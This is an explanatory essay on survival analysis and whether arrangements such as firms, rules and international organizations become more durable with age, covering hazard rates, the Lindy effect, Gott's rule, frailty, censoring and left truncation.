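# Do Arrangements Grow More Durable as They Persist? Age-Dependent Hazard Rates, from Firms and Regimes to the AI Era

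## What does it mean for an arrangement to grow more durable with age?

Firms, laws, governments and machines all end eventually, and researchers in several fields have asked whether the risk of ending changes with age. To answer this, they use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. An arrangement here means any rule, institution, regime, commitment or technical system whose age people can measure and whose end they can identify. A reversal is the end of an arrangement, whether by repeal, overthrow, replacement or abandonment.

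If asked whether a three-year-old rule or a two-hundred-year-old rule is more likely to be gone in ten years, most people would pick the younger one. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) asks the same question about two books, one in print for three years and one for three hundred. The Lindy effect is the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer expected futures. The usual guess is often a good one, but the reasons can differ. The old rule may have become harder to repeal over two centuries, it may have been hard to repeal from the start, or the country's legislators may now seldom repeal anything. These explanations lead to different forecasts for the three-year-old rule and for anything else that is new, including the first laws and company commitments on artificial intelligence.

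### Hazard rate, survival function and half-life

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an arrangement ends now, given that it has lasted until now. Arrangements that have already ended are therefore left out of the calculation. Suppose that of 1,000 rules only 100 reach the age of 80, and that five of those end within the following year. The hazard rate at age 80 is then about 5% a year, although the five make up only 0.5% of the original thousand. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likens the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may be different at the next.

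The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an arrangement lasts beyond age t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The half-life is the age at which S(t) reaches one half, when half of a starting group has disappeared.

Hazard and survival carry the same information, and Rodríguez (2018), in *Survival Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from Princeton, derives one from the other in a few lines. Write f(t) for the rate at which members of the original group end at age t. Dividing by the share still standing gives the hazard, h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Since f(t) is just the speed at which S(t) drops, the hazard equals the downward slope of the logarithm of S(t). Adding up that slope from age zero, where S is 1, gives

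S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t.

Statisticians call H(t) the cumulative hazard. The formula implies that survival to a given age depends on the total hazard up to that age, not on how it was spread over the years. A rule that faces a hazard of 8% a year for five years and then 2% a year for another five has a cumulative hazard of 0.5, as does a rule that faces 5% a year for ten years. Both have a chance of exp(−0.5), about 61%, of lasting the decade.

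### Falling, constant and rising hazards

If the hazard is constant, an arrangement's age doesn't affect its chance of surviving. A rule with a constant 5% annual risk of ending has a 61% chance of lasting another ten years, whether it is three years old or two hundred. Its remaining half-life is always about 14 years. Statisticians call this case memoryless because, once the rate is known, the rule's past survival adds no information about its future.

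Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard, and so do many groups of species. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that, within one ecological setting, a species' chance of dying out in the next interval does not depend on how long it has already existed. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, tested the idea on fossil genera of even-toed hoofed mammals, the order that includes antelopes, pigs and hippos. She plotted the share of genera still surviving, on a logarithmic scale, against duration. A constant hazard gives a straight line on such a plot, a rising hazard gives a curve that steepens, and a falling hazard gives one that flattens out. A straight line fitted the data best. Van Valen's explanation was that each species competes with others that keep changing too, so none stays ahead permanently. A constant hazard can therefore arise from competition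 in which experience brings no lasting advantage, as well as from pure chance.

The usual starting point for hazards that change with age is the Weibull distribution, which has two parameters. In Rodríguez's notation, its hazard is h(t) = pλ^p·t^(p−1) and its survival function is S(t) = exp(−(λt)^p). The parameter λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter p determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls when p is below 1, stays constant when p equals 1, and rises when p is above 1.

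The shape of the hazard curve makes little difference in the short run but a very large one in the long run. The table compares three arrangements, each with a 61% chance of lasting ten years.

| | Shape 0.5 (falling) | Shape 1 (constant) | Shape 2 (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at age 1 | 7.9% a year | 5% a year | 1% a year |
| Hazard at age 10 | 2.5% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| Hazard at age 50 | 1.1% a year | 5% a year | 50% a year |
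| Chance of lasting 10 years | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Half-life from the start | 19 years | 14 years | 12 years |
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 33% | 8% | about 4 in a million |
| Chance of another 10 years after reaching 50 | 90% | 61% | 0.4% |

All three shapes have a cumulative hazard of 0.5 at age ten. Going from age ten to age 50 multiplies it by 5^p, or about 2.2, 5 and 25 respectively, which raises it to 1.1, 2.5 and 12.5. We can therefore infer very little about survival through the first half-century from survival through the first decade.

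The timing of endings within the decade is a weak clue. By the fifth year, about 30% of arrangements with the falling hazard would have ended, compared with 22% with the constant hazard and 12% with the rising one. Among twenty arrangements, those rates would give roughly six, four and two endings, and chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. A real hazard may also change direction. NIST describes products whose failure rate drops at first, stays level for most of their working life and then climbs, a pattern that no single Weibull curve can reproduce.

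### Hardening, learning and safer times

Suppose a researcher finds that old arrangements of some kind end less often per year than young ones. This finding has at least three possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that such arrangements grow stronger with age.

An arrangement can grow more durable by hardening, which means that its persistence lowers its own hazard rate. A tax rule might harden because accountants train in it and businesses sign long contracts around it, making it harder to repeal each year. Ord's examples of a strengthening process are an organism or an institution that learns from the stresses it has survived.

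Another possibility is that only the observer's knowledge has changed. Ord gives the example of a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. Each year without a decay makes a long half-life more probable, but the isotope itself does not change. He describes this as "an evidential increase in its robustness" with "no causal increase".

Suppose a new rule is equally likely to be sturdy, with a constant hazard of 1% a year, or fragile, with a constant hazard of 20%. On the first day, its estimated hazard is 10.5%. A sturdy rule has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a fragile one 14%, so if the rule survives a decade, the probability that it is sturdy rises to about 87%. Its estimated hazard falls to 3.5%, even though the rule itself has not changed. Much the same happens in a group whose members differ in ways the researcher cannot see. Statisticians call these unseen differences frailty.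 The fragile members drop out early, so the average risk of those remaining falls.

The last possibility is a period effect, a change in risk that comes with the calendar date and affects arrangements of every age. If coups become rare across a region after a certain year, a government that has held power for forty years becomes safer, and so does one that took office last spring. Someone who followed only the older government would see its hazard fall as it aged and might attribute the decline to age. Comparing old and young governments in the same calendar year helps avoid this mistake.

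These explanations can all be true of the same arrangement at once, but they have different implications for deliberately keeping an arrangement alive. Suppose a legislature bars repeal of a new rule for ten years. If rules of this kind harden simply by being in force, the rule will have a lower hazard after the ten years than it had at the start. If they do not harden, and only observers learn, a fragile rule will still be just as fragile, and its survival will not be evidence of sturdiness because nothing could have ended it in that time. If a period effect is responsible, the rule will face the risk common to all rules at that point, which can rise again. Only hardening gives a reason to think that getting an arrangement through its early years will in itself make it safer.

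### Arrangements that have not ended yet

Rodríguez writes that survival data need "well-defined start and end points", but many of the most interesting arrangements have not ended yet. A rule that took effect in 2016 and is still in force in 2026 has a lifetime of at least ten years. That lifetime is right-censored, meaning that observation stops before the rule ends, so only a minimum is known.

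Leaving out arrangements that are still running biases the answer, because the arrangements that last longest are the most likely to be still running. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that the hazard was roughly constant with age. Using only the firms that both entered and left the data within the period, they estimated a hazard of 9.9% a year, with a half-life of about seven years. Yet it took almost twelve years for half of the firms that entered in 1975 to disappear. Including the 6,873 firms that survived to the end of the period lowered the estimate to 5.8% a year. That rate implies a half-life of twelve years, in line with the 1975 firms (the paper's own summary figure is "about a decade").

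The correction is simple when the hazard is constant. The best estimate is the number of endings divided by the total years all the firms lived through, so a surviving firm adds to the years but not to the endings. When the hazard may vary with age, a case that has ended enters the calculation as the probability of ending at exactly that age, and a case still running enters as the probability of lasting at least that long.

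No method can make up for a shortage of endings, however. The NIST handbook notes that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many units fail, not on how many are observed. A test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand do. The handbook calls this a paradox of reliability analysis, since the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to prove it. Researchers have the same problem with very durable institutions, because few of them end, and with very young ones. From a dozen new rules, none of which has ended, they can put an upper limit on the early hazard but learn almost nothing about its shape.

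### What counts as an end

Someone has to decide what counts as an ending before doing any of this arithmetic. NIST leaves that decision to the engineer and the customer. They will rarely disagree about whether a light bulb has failed, but it is harder to decide whether an organization has ended.

Daepp and colleagues counted a firm as dead when it stopped reporting sales in the database. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45.1% of these deaths, bankruptcies 4.5% and liquidations 3.5%. A firm that a competitor buys at a high price no longer exists as a listed company, but its factories may keep running. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as deaths, and every other exit is treated as censored, this change of definition alone lowers the hazard about tenfold, from 5.8% to about 0.5% a year, and raises the half-life from twelve years to around 150. The longer half-life overstates how long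 firms last, since some of those that were bought would otherwise have failed, and another 28% of deaths are recorded only as "other".

International organizations raise a different difficulty, because many continue in name after they have stopped doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, the political scientist Julia Gray (2018) examined international economic organizations from 1950 onwards and classed about 52% as alive and functioning, about 10% as essentially dead and nearly 38% as "zombies", which endure without being truly active. The share of her sample that has ended is therefore about a tenth if zombies count as surviving, and almost half if they don't. *Death of international organizations*, which covers intergovernmental organizations of all kinds from 1815 to 2015, reports that more than a third have died. That share is not directly comparable with Gray's, because it covers another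 135 years and many other kinds of organization. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) notes that a dormant organization can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost, so that its members can revive it when politics changes.

Two histories from the same brief show that an organization's name does not always change when its purpose does. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. As the money wound down in the 1950s, the organization lost its central purpose, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with a new mission in economic policy and data. The World Bank also began with post-war reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan largely took over that task. In the 1960s, under its president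 George Woods, the Bank became a development institution but kept its name.

A researcher who defines an ending as a change of name would count one here, that of the European organization in 1961, at the age of 13. A researcher who defines it as the end of the original purpose would count two, and one who counts only organizations dissolved by their members would find none.

The choice can also change the apparent effect of age. Suppose that organizations which lose their purpose when young tend to dissolve, while older ones, with more staff and more members to please, tend to find a new mission, as the World Bank did. The hazard would then fall with age if we counted dissolutions, but might not if we counted abandoned missions. The count of dissolutions is the relevant one for judging whether a body will still exist in fifty years, but it is little help in judging whether the body will still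 be doing what its founders intended.

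## What does the Lindy effect show about how long old things will last?

Writers have used "Lindy effect" to mean several different claims about age and remaining life, and long forecasts depend heavily on which claim is used. The effect also has several possible causes, most of which don't involve individual things becoming more durable as they age.

### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people in show business met at night to discuss whose career was finished. In *Lindy's Law*, an article for *The New Republic*, Goldman (1964) reported their theory that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure". In his examples, however, more exposure shortens a career. A comedian who took on a weekly programme would probably not survive beyond the first season, while one who kept to specials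 and guest appearances might last into old age. On this theory, comedians have a limited stock of material and use some of it up with every appearance.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot kept the name but reversed the idea. In *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), he proposed that a person's future output will, on average, equal what they have produced so far. Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended this from careers to anything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan. He expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it survives ten more years, he expects it to last another fifty from then. Taleb treats this as a sign that the book is robust and connects it with his wider theory of things that grow stronger under stress. Ord, who traces this history, finds it unclear whether Goldman's regulars had the same principle in mind.

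### Broad and narrow versions

The broad version of the Lindy effect claims only that expected remaining life grows with age. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, calls this "anti-aging". Any hazard rate that keeps falling with age produces it, including a Weibull hazard with a shape parameter below 1.

The narrow versions are more exact: remaining life equals present age. This could refer to the median remaining life, which an arrangement has an even chance of exceeding, or to the mean. If the median equals the age at every age, the share of survivors must halve each time the age doubles. Of 1,000 rules that reach the age of 10, 500 would reach 20, 250 would reach 40 and 125 would reach 80. More generally, each doubling of age may multiply the number of survivors by some other fixed fraction. The survival function is then

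S(t) = (m/t)^α,

where m is the age at which counting starts and α sets how steeply survival drops. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and its long tail is an example of a power law. The logarithm of S(t) is α·log(m) − α·log(t), and its downward slope, which is the hazard, is α/t. A rule aged 80 therefore has half the hazard of a rule aged 40.

An arrangement that has reached age a lasts to a later age t with probability (a/t)^α. Setting this probability to one half gives a median remaining life of a(2^(1/α) − 1), which equals a only when α is 1. Integrating the same probability over t from a onwards gives a mean remaining life of a/(α − 1), as Cook shows in a blog post. The mean equals a only when α is 2, and it is infinite when α is 1 or less.

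The two narrow versions therefore cannot both be true of the same arrangements. For Taleb's forty-year-old book, they give these forecasts:

| | Median version (α = 1) | Mean version (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at age 40 | 2.5% a year | 5% a year |
| Chance of another 10 years | 80% | 64% |
| Chance of another 40 years | 50% | 25% |
| Median remaining life | 40 years | about 17 years |
| Mean remaining life | infinite | 40 years |

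Under the mean version, a book with an expected forty years left has only a one-in-four chance of lasting that long, because a few books that stay in print for centuries pull the average up.

The gap can be much larger over longer periods. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, considered how long a detected signal from an alien technology would last. They assumed that lifetimes follow a power law between one year and a billion years, and that signals have started at a steady rate over the galaxy's history. With the mean version's exponent, 95% of detected signals would last less than 20 years. Putting the median version's exponent into their formula raises that limit to about 350 million years. Nobody has observed any such lifetimes, so the answer depends on which exponent is chosen.

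Neither version can hold down to age zero, where a hazard of α/t would be infinite. A common fix is to add a constant c to the age, which gives a hazard of α/(t + c). *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that this modified Pareto distribution is the only one whose median remaining life rises in a straight line with age.

### A Lindy effect without a falling hazard

Ord's main result is that the Lindy effect can hold even if arrangements do not become safer as they age, as long as nobody knows how large the hazard is.

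Take a rule with a constant hazard of k, so that its chance of lasting to age t is e^(−kt). Now suppose that k is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, K. The overall chance of survival is the average of e^(−kt) across all those values:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, e^(−Kt) shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. The median remaining life therefore approaches the rule's age, and the estimated hazard approaches 1/t.

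If the maximum hazard is 20% a year, the estimated hazard is 10% when the rule is new, 6.9% at age 10, 2% at age 50 and 1% at age 100. When new, the rule has a 10% chance of reaching 50 and a 5% chance of reaching 100, so an observer who finds it still in force at 50 should give it even odds of reaching 100. The estimate falls even though the rule's actual hazard stays at k, as with Ord's isotope of unknown half-life. The same arithmetic applies to a group of rules with different constant hazards.

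The effect can appear even if every rule weakens as it ages. Ord lets the hazard be k·t^β, with the scale k again unknown and uniform between zero and K. The tail of the lifetime distribution is then a Pareto curve with α equal to β + 1. If β is 1, each rule's hazard is proportional to its age, but α is 2, so the mean remaining life still approaches the rule's age, as Mandelbrot and Taleb described. A rule that has survived to 100 probably has an unusually low k, and this raises its expected remaining life by more than aging reduces it.

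The result depends on the range of hazards that people consider possible, because the long tail comes from values of k very close to zero. If every rule of this kind faces at least a 1% annual risk, the estimated hazard cannot fall below 1%, and the median remaining life cannot exceed 69 years, however old the rule is. The estimated hazard still falls with age at first, but it eventually levels off and the Lindy effect fades.

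If the hazard grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, because even rules that started with a very low hazard soon face a high one. Ord suggests that this helps explain why human lifespans don't show the effect, since the risk of death rises roughly exponentially in later life. There is also much less to learn about a person than about a new rule, because life tables already record millions of deaths, and one person's survival to a given age barely changes what an observer believes about human mortality.

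### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a result closely related to Ord's in the early nineteenth century. He wanted to estimate the chance that an unbroken run, such as the sun rising each morning, would end. He imagined someone repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls, and returning it each time. If every proportion is equally likely at the start and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2).

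On this reasoning, a rule that has survived ten annual votes on its repeal would have a one in twelve chance of being repealed at the next vote, and an even chance of surviving the next eleven. The contents of the urn never change, so the forecast again lengthens only because we learn more about them. The starting assumption is strong, however, because it gives a new rule a 50% chance of being repealed at its first vote.

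### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar forecast for the Berlin Wall by assuming that he had visited it at a random point in its existence. The Wall was eight years old when he visited in 1969, and there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three times its current age left, and at the end it would have a third of its current age left. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

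Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*, with a wider interval for scientific use. With 95% confidence, a thing's remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. The same reasoning gives even odds that it will last at least as long again as it already has, which is the median version of the Lindy effect.

Gott then tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day his article appeared. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the predicted intervals. Gott also tested the rule on 313 world leaders in power that day, and its predictions held for about 94% of them, assuming that the few still in office in 2016 don't stay past the age of 100.

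These results don't show that an old play is safer than a new one. The intervals are very wide. For a play that had been running for 100 days, the method predicted a further run of between two and a half days and almost eleven years. The method should also succeed about 95% of the time for any collection of things observed at random moments in their lives, whether their hazard rates fall, rise or stay constant. Gott himself calculated from actuarial tables that 96% of people would die within the intervals his method assigned to them, although the Lindy effect doesn't apply to people. The tests therefore support only his assumption about random timing.

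### Why a calibrated estimate can be badly wrong

An estimate of remaining life is calibrated, in Ord's sense, if it is too high as often as it is too low. Present age always meets this standard over a complete lifetime. If a man who will die at 80 guesses every year that his remaining years equal his current age, his guess is too low until he is 40 and too high after that.

His answers are also very inaccurate. At 10 he predicts another 10 years but has 70, and at 70 he predicts another 70 but has 10. Over his life, the average error is 40 years. If everyone died at exactly 80, subtracting a person's age from 80 would give no error. Using present age as the estimate gives the smallest average error only when lifetimes follow the Pareto curve with α equal to 1.

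The high and low answers also balance only if we include every age. If we question only seventy-year-olds in that population, every estimate is too high. The physicist Carlton Caves based his criticism of Gott on this point. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, uses the example of a woman on her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Physics World reported that Caves also proposed a bet on how long a group of dogs would live. Gott declined, saying that he doesn't bet and that this bet was biased against his theory.

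*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), a later paper with the same main title, sets out what an observer should do instead. Before learning the thing's age, the observer has some belief about how long things of this kind last, which gives a probability S(t) of lasting longer than t. Once the observer learns that the thing has reached age a, they rule out all shorter lifetimes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For any S, the chance of lasting to twice the present age is then S(2a)/S(a). This is one half at every age only if S falls in proportion to 1/t, and the randomness of the visit gives no reason to think it does.

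In a second argument, Gott suggested that someone who knows nothing about how long a thing lasts should first treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. They should then assign less probability to longer lifetimes, because each contains more other moments at which the observation could have happened. Ord confirms that these two steps produce the Pareto curve with α equal to 1, but adds that almost any further knowledge about similar things would change the curve. Caves rejects the second step because an observer is also more likely to find a long-lived thing still in progress, and the two effects cancel out.

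Caves accepts the rule for things with "no identifiable time scales", meaning that nothing is known about how long they typically last, but few cases meet that condition. In 1996 Gott applied his method to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917, and predicted with 95% confidence that the next win would come between 1999 and 5077. The team won in 2005. Gott's rule gave a 10% chance of a win by then, while assuming that each of the 30 major-league teams was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. One win is not enough to show which forecast was better, but the second used information about baseball that the first left out.

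### A random walk towards an end

Taleb proposed another mechanism in 2021. Each thing starts with the same level of robustness, which then moves up or down at random, and the thing ends if the level drops to a fixed minimum, called an absorbing barrier. Lifetimes in this model have a power-law tail with α equal to one half, which makes the median remaining life three times the present age.

Unlike the balls in Laplace's urn, the survivors here have changed. An arrangement that has lasted a century has probably drifted well away from the barrier and become sturdier than it was at the start. But its age did not cause the drift, and its next move is as likely to be down as up. Without the barrier for the first ten years, the arrangement would on average have been no sturdier at the end of them than at the beginning. So the model doesn't describe hardening, although a historian who compared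 the arrangement's early and late condition could easily mistake it for that.

### Where the pattern appears

Ord distinguishes two forms of the effect. An empirical Lindy effect is a pattern in recorded lifetimes, which researchers can confirm or refute by counting. An epistemic Lindy effect is a pattern in the estimates a well-informed person would make, and it depends on that person's prior beliefs. The two coincide if the person knows the full distribution of lifetimes.

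The evidence from living things is mixed. Many insects, frogs, rodents and grasses produce large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so their risk of dying falls over much of their lives. This counts against Taleb's division between perishable and non-perishable things, because a frog is perishable and still shows the effect. For whole groups of species, the risk of extinction often doesn't fall with age. It was roughly constant for the hoofed mammals that Žliobaitė studied and for most other orders of mammals in the same fossil database.

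Whether a Lindy effect appears can also depend on how broadly the researcher defines the group. No single radioactive isotope shows one, but a mixture of many isotopes does, because the less stable isotopes decay first.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found the pattern in facts from 107 Wikipedia articles, counting a fact as finished when a meaningfully different value replaced it. Karhade grouped the facts by how they tended to change and fitted a Weibull curve to each group. The shape parameter was below 1 in every group, so facts that had stood for longer were less likely to be replaced. Karhade also found one exception, chemotherapy drugs, in a set of medical records, but those records were simulated. The Wikipedia results do not show that any individual fact became more secure, since differences in frailty among the facts in each group could produce the same pattern.

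A hazard may not keep falling indefinitely. *The life and death of football team runs* (2026) measured runs, which are spells of collective movement by a team, second by second. The chance of a run ending was highest just after it began and then dropped sharply, roughly in proportion to 1/(t + c), the hazard of the modified Pareto distribution. It reached its lowest point around the middle of the range of ages in the data, then rose modestly. Someone who saw only the early decline would have predicted much longer runs than the teams produced. Ord similarly warns that Pareto forecasts can depend heavily on lifetimes far longer than any on record.

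### What the age of one institution tells us

People usually ask how long an institution will last because it is already old, so they seldom observe it at a random moment in its life. Gott's argument depends on random timing and does not cover cases picked for their age. That leaves the method Caves recommends, which starts from a belief about the hazards such institutions face.

The table applies four such beliefs to a rule that has been in force for 200 years.

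| Belief about the rule's own hazard | Chance of another 10 years | Chance of another 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with age, as 1/t | 95% | 50% |
| Constant but unknown, between 0 and 20% a year | 95% | 50% |
| Constant but unknown, between 1% and 20% a year | 86% | 7% |
| Rises in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | 91% | 25% |

All four give the rule a good chance of lasting another decade. A new rule with an unknown constant hazard between 0 and 20% would have only a 43% chance, so knowing a rule's age helps with short-term forecasts. The forecast chances of lasting another two centuries range from 7% to 50%, mostly because of different beliefs about very low hazards, which the rule's survival to age 200 does little to test.

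The first two beliefs give identical forecasts, although the rule has hardened in one case and has not changed in the other. Waiting longer would not show which is true of this one rule. Ord notes that an observer could tell such cases apart by inspecting the object closely or experimenting on it repeatedly. Nobody can rerun a rule's history, but a historian can check whether repeal would have taken less effort or fewer votes a century ago than it does now. Inspection may also turn up more pressing evidence. Cook points out that the Pareto forecast assumes we know nothing except the age, so if the legislature has already scheduled a repeal vote for next month, the forecast has to start from the likely result of that vote.

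## How can a group seem to harden when none of its members does?

A researcher who studies many rules instead of one can count how many end at each age and draw a hazard curve. But that curve describes the group, and frailty can make it fall steeply even if no member's own hazard changes.

Imagine a government sets up 1,000 agencies on the same day. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 10% a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. Neither rate changes, and outsiders can't tell which agencies are which.

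| Age | Fragile agencies left | Sturdy agencies left | Group hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% a year |
| 10 | 184 | 452 | 3.6% a year |
| 20 | 68 | 409 | 2.3% a year |
| 30 | 25 | 370 | 1.6% a year |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% a year |

The group hazard is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many agencies of each kind remain. It starts at 5.5% and approaches 1% as the fragile agencies disappear.

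Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, point out that the same thing may be happening among released prisoners. The rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This could happen without anyone settling down if the group contains some people who have reformed and some who have not, each with a constant risk.

Sorting of this kind can even hide that every member is weakening. In another of their examples, every member's hazard grows exponentially with age, but twice as fast in one half of the group as in the other. With their figures, the group hazard climbs to about 6% a year at age 40, then drops to about 1.3% by age 48 as the last of the faster-aging half die out. After that it rises again. In data from only those eight years, the group would seem to be getting much safer.

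Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin show that this pattern can arise even if no single marriage goes through a "seven-year itch". If the risk of divorce rises steadily in 95% of marriages and is always zero in the other 5%, the combined rate still rises and then falls. A model in which some members face no risk is called a split-population model, and Milan Svolik has used one to study democracies.

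### Gamma frailty

In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. They concluded that standard tables, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age.

Real groups seldom divide neatly into two kinds, so researchers often assume that frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. If each member has a constant hazard drawn from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, the group hazard at age t is

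h(t) = α/(β + t).

At the start, the gamma distribution gives members with a constant hazard k a weight proportional to k^(α−1)·e^(−βk). A fraction e^(−kt) of them survive to age t, so their weight among the survivors is proportional to k^(α−1)·e^(−(β+t)k). This is a gamma distribution with the same shape, α, but with rate β + t instead of β. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the survivors' average hazard is α/(β + t).

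The average hazard at the start is α/β. The rate β, measured in years, is the age at which the group hazard has fallen to half its starting value. The shape α is a pure number, and a larger α means the members are more alike, because the standard deviation of their starting hazards is the average divided by √α. A group with α = 1 and β = 10 starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% at age 10 and 2.5% at age 30. A group with α = 4 and β = 40 also starts at 10%, but its members are more alike, so its hazard is still 8% at age 10 and 5.7% at age 30.

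This is the hazard of the modified Pareto distribution, with β as the constant added to age. In *Exploring the equivalence of two common mixture models for duration data*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2019) describe that distribution as a mixture of memoryless lifetimes. Ord's uniform spread of hazards gives a similar long tail.

Lomax (1954) found that failure rates fell with age in four types of business in Poughkeepsie, New York, between 1844 and 1926, and that a hyperbolic curve described the decline well. The rates may have fallen because businesses learned from experience or because the weaker ones closed first, and the fit of the curve does not distinguish between these explanations.

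The gamma distribution also has a mathematical justification. Abbring and van den Berg prove in *The Unobserved Heterogeneity Distribution in Duration Analysis* that, in a large class of models, the distribution of frailty among survivors approaches a gamma distribution as the group ages, often quickly, whatever its initial shape. The two kinds of agency are an exception, because eventually only the sturdy kind is left and the group hazard levels off at 1% instead of falling towards zero.

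### Records that start late

Many datasets begin long after the institutions they cover were founded. A database that starts in 1950 and includes only institutions that existed then omits all those that had already ended. This is called left truncation, and it can distort the hazard curve in two ways.

A researcher might mistakenly treat every institution alive in 1950 as newly born that year. Suppose ten institutions started each year from 1850, with a hazard of 10% a year for their first ten years and 2% after that. About 217 would be alive in 1950, 63 of them under ten years old. Their average hazard would be 4.3%, so the researcher would estimate the hazard in the first year of life at 4.3% instead of 10%. The steep early fall in the hazard would look much gentler.

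The opposite mistake is to use the true founding dates but count the years before 1950 as years in which an ending could have appeared in the data. An institution founded in 1900 had to survive until 1950 to be in the database. If institutions have a constant hazard of 5% and have started at a steady rate for centuries, those alive in 1950 are 20 years old on average and will last another 20 on average. Dividing endings by the full 40 years per institution gives a hazard of 2.5%, half the true figure. The error is largest at young ages. The apparent hazard is zero at founding, 2.5% at age 20 and 3.75% at age 60, so it rises with age even though the true hazard is constant.

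The correction is to enter each case at its true age. The institution from 1900 enters the data in 1950 at age 50, and the researcher compares it only with others that have reached at least that age. If it ends in 1970, it contributes the probability of ending at 70 given survival to 50, which is f(70)/S(50). This recovers the right hazard in both examples, but only for ages that the data cover. If every institution in the database was already over 20 in 1950 and no new ones join, the hazard during the first 20 years remains unknown. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of frailty, because most of the fragile institutions from 1900 had ended before recording began.

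Sampling whatever exists today produces a related bias, which statisticians call length-biased sampling. A snapshot overrepresents long-lived things because they are around for more of the time. If the government in the earlier example had set up equal numbers of fragile agencies, lasting ten years on average, and sturdy ones, lasting 100, every year for centuries, the sturdy kind would make up half of all new agencies but 91% of those operating on any given day. The average hazard would be 1.8% for operating agencies and 5.5% for new ones, so anyone who judged a new agency's prospects by the existing ones would be far too optimistic.

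Histories and case studies have the same problem, and they usually lack the dates needed to correct it. Ord quotes Taleb's remark that "those technologies that were prone to aging are already dead". Survivors can also appear to have grown tougher when they were merely lucky. If every crisis destroys half of the institutions it hits, at random, about 31 out of 1,000 will survive five crises. A historian who sees those 31 recover repeatedly may well conclude that each crisis taught them something, even though a sixth would still destroy about half of them.

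### Safer times or older institutions

Comparing old and young institutions in the same year removes period effects, but institutions of different ages were also founded at different times. If those from the 1950s are less likely to fail today than those from the 2010s, they may have hardened, or the 1950s may have been a better time to start.

No dataset can fully separate these influences, because the calendar date is always the founding date plus the age. Let the logarithm of the hazard change by a for each year of age, by b for each later founding year and by c for each calendar year. Adding these up, and replacing the calendar date with founding date plus age, gives

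(a + c) × age + (b + c) × founding date.

The data therefore determine a + c and b + c, but not a, b and c separately. For instance, institutions might harden by 3% a year while nothing else changes. The figures would be the same if age had no effect, the world became 3% safer each year and each year's new institutions were 3% more fragile than the last. Data on more institutions would not rule out the second account, however contrived it may sound.

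Only steady trends are impossible to separate. If the hazard halves in 1990 at every age, a researcher can recognize a period effect, because institutions founded in different years reach a given age at different dates. When the trends are steady, the researcher has to make an assumption. *Transition models in a non-stationary environment* describes a hazard that depends on both duration and calendar date, and notes that the usual way of estimating it requires choosing its mathematical form in advance. One study it cites ignores duration and lets the hazard vary between two-year calendar periods. A researcher can also replace the calendar date with a measure of whatever they think makes some years more dangerous, such as the number of wars or coups in the region, provided that measure doesn't follow a steady trend too.

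### Why lifetimes alone cannot settle it

Even with complete records and no period effects, hardening and frailty can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose every institution in one group has a hazard of 1/(10 + t) at age t, so each one hardens as its hazard falls from 10% a year at founding to 5% at age ten. In a second group, each institution has a constant hazard drawn from a gamma distribution with α = 1 and β = 10. The share surviving to age t is 10/(10 + t) in both groups, so even a million lifetimes from each would not show which group's members had hardened.

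A mixture of constant hazards can also reproduce any Weibull curve with a falling hazard, as Heckman and Taber show in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*.

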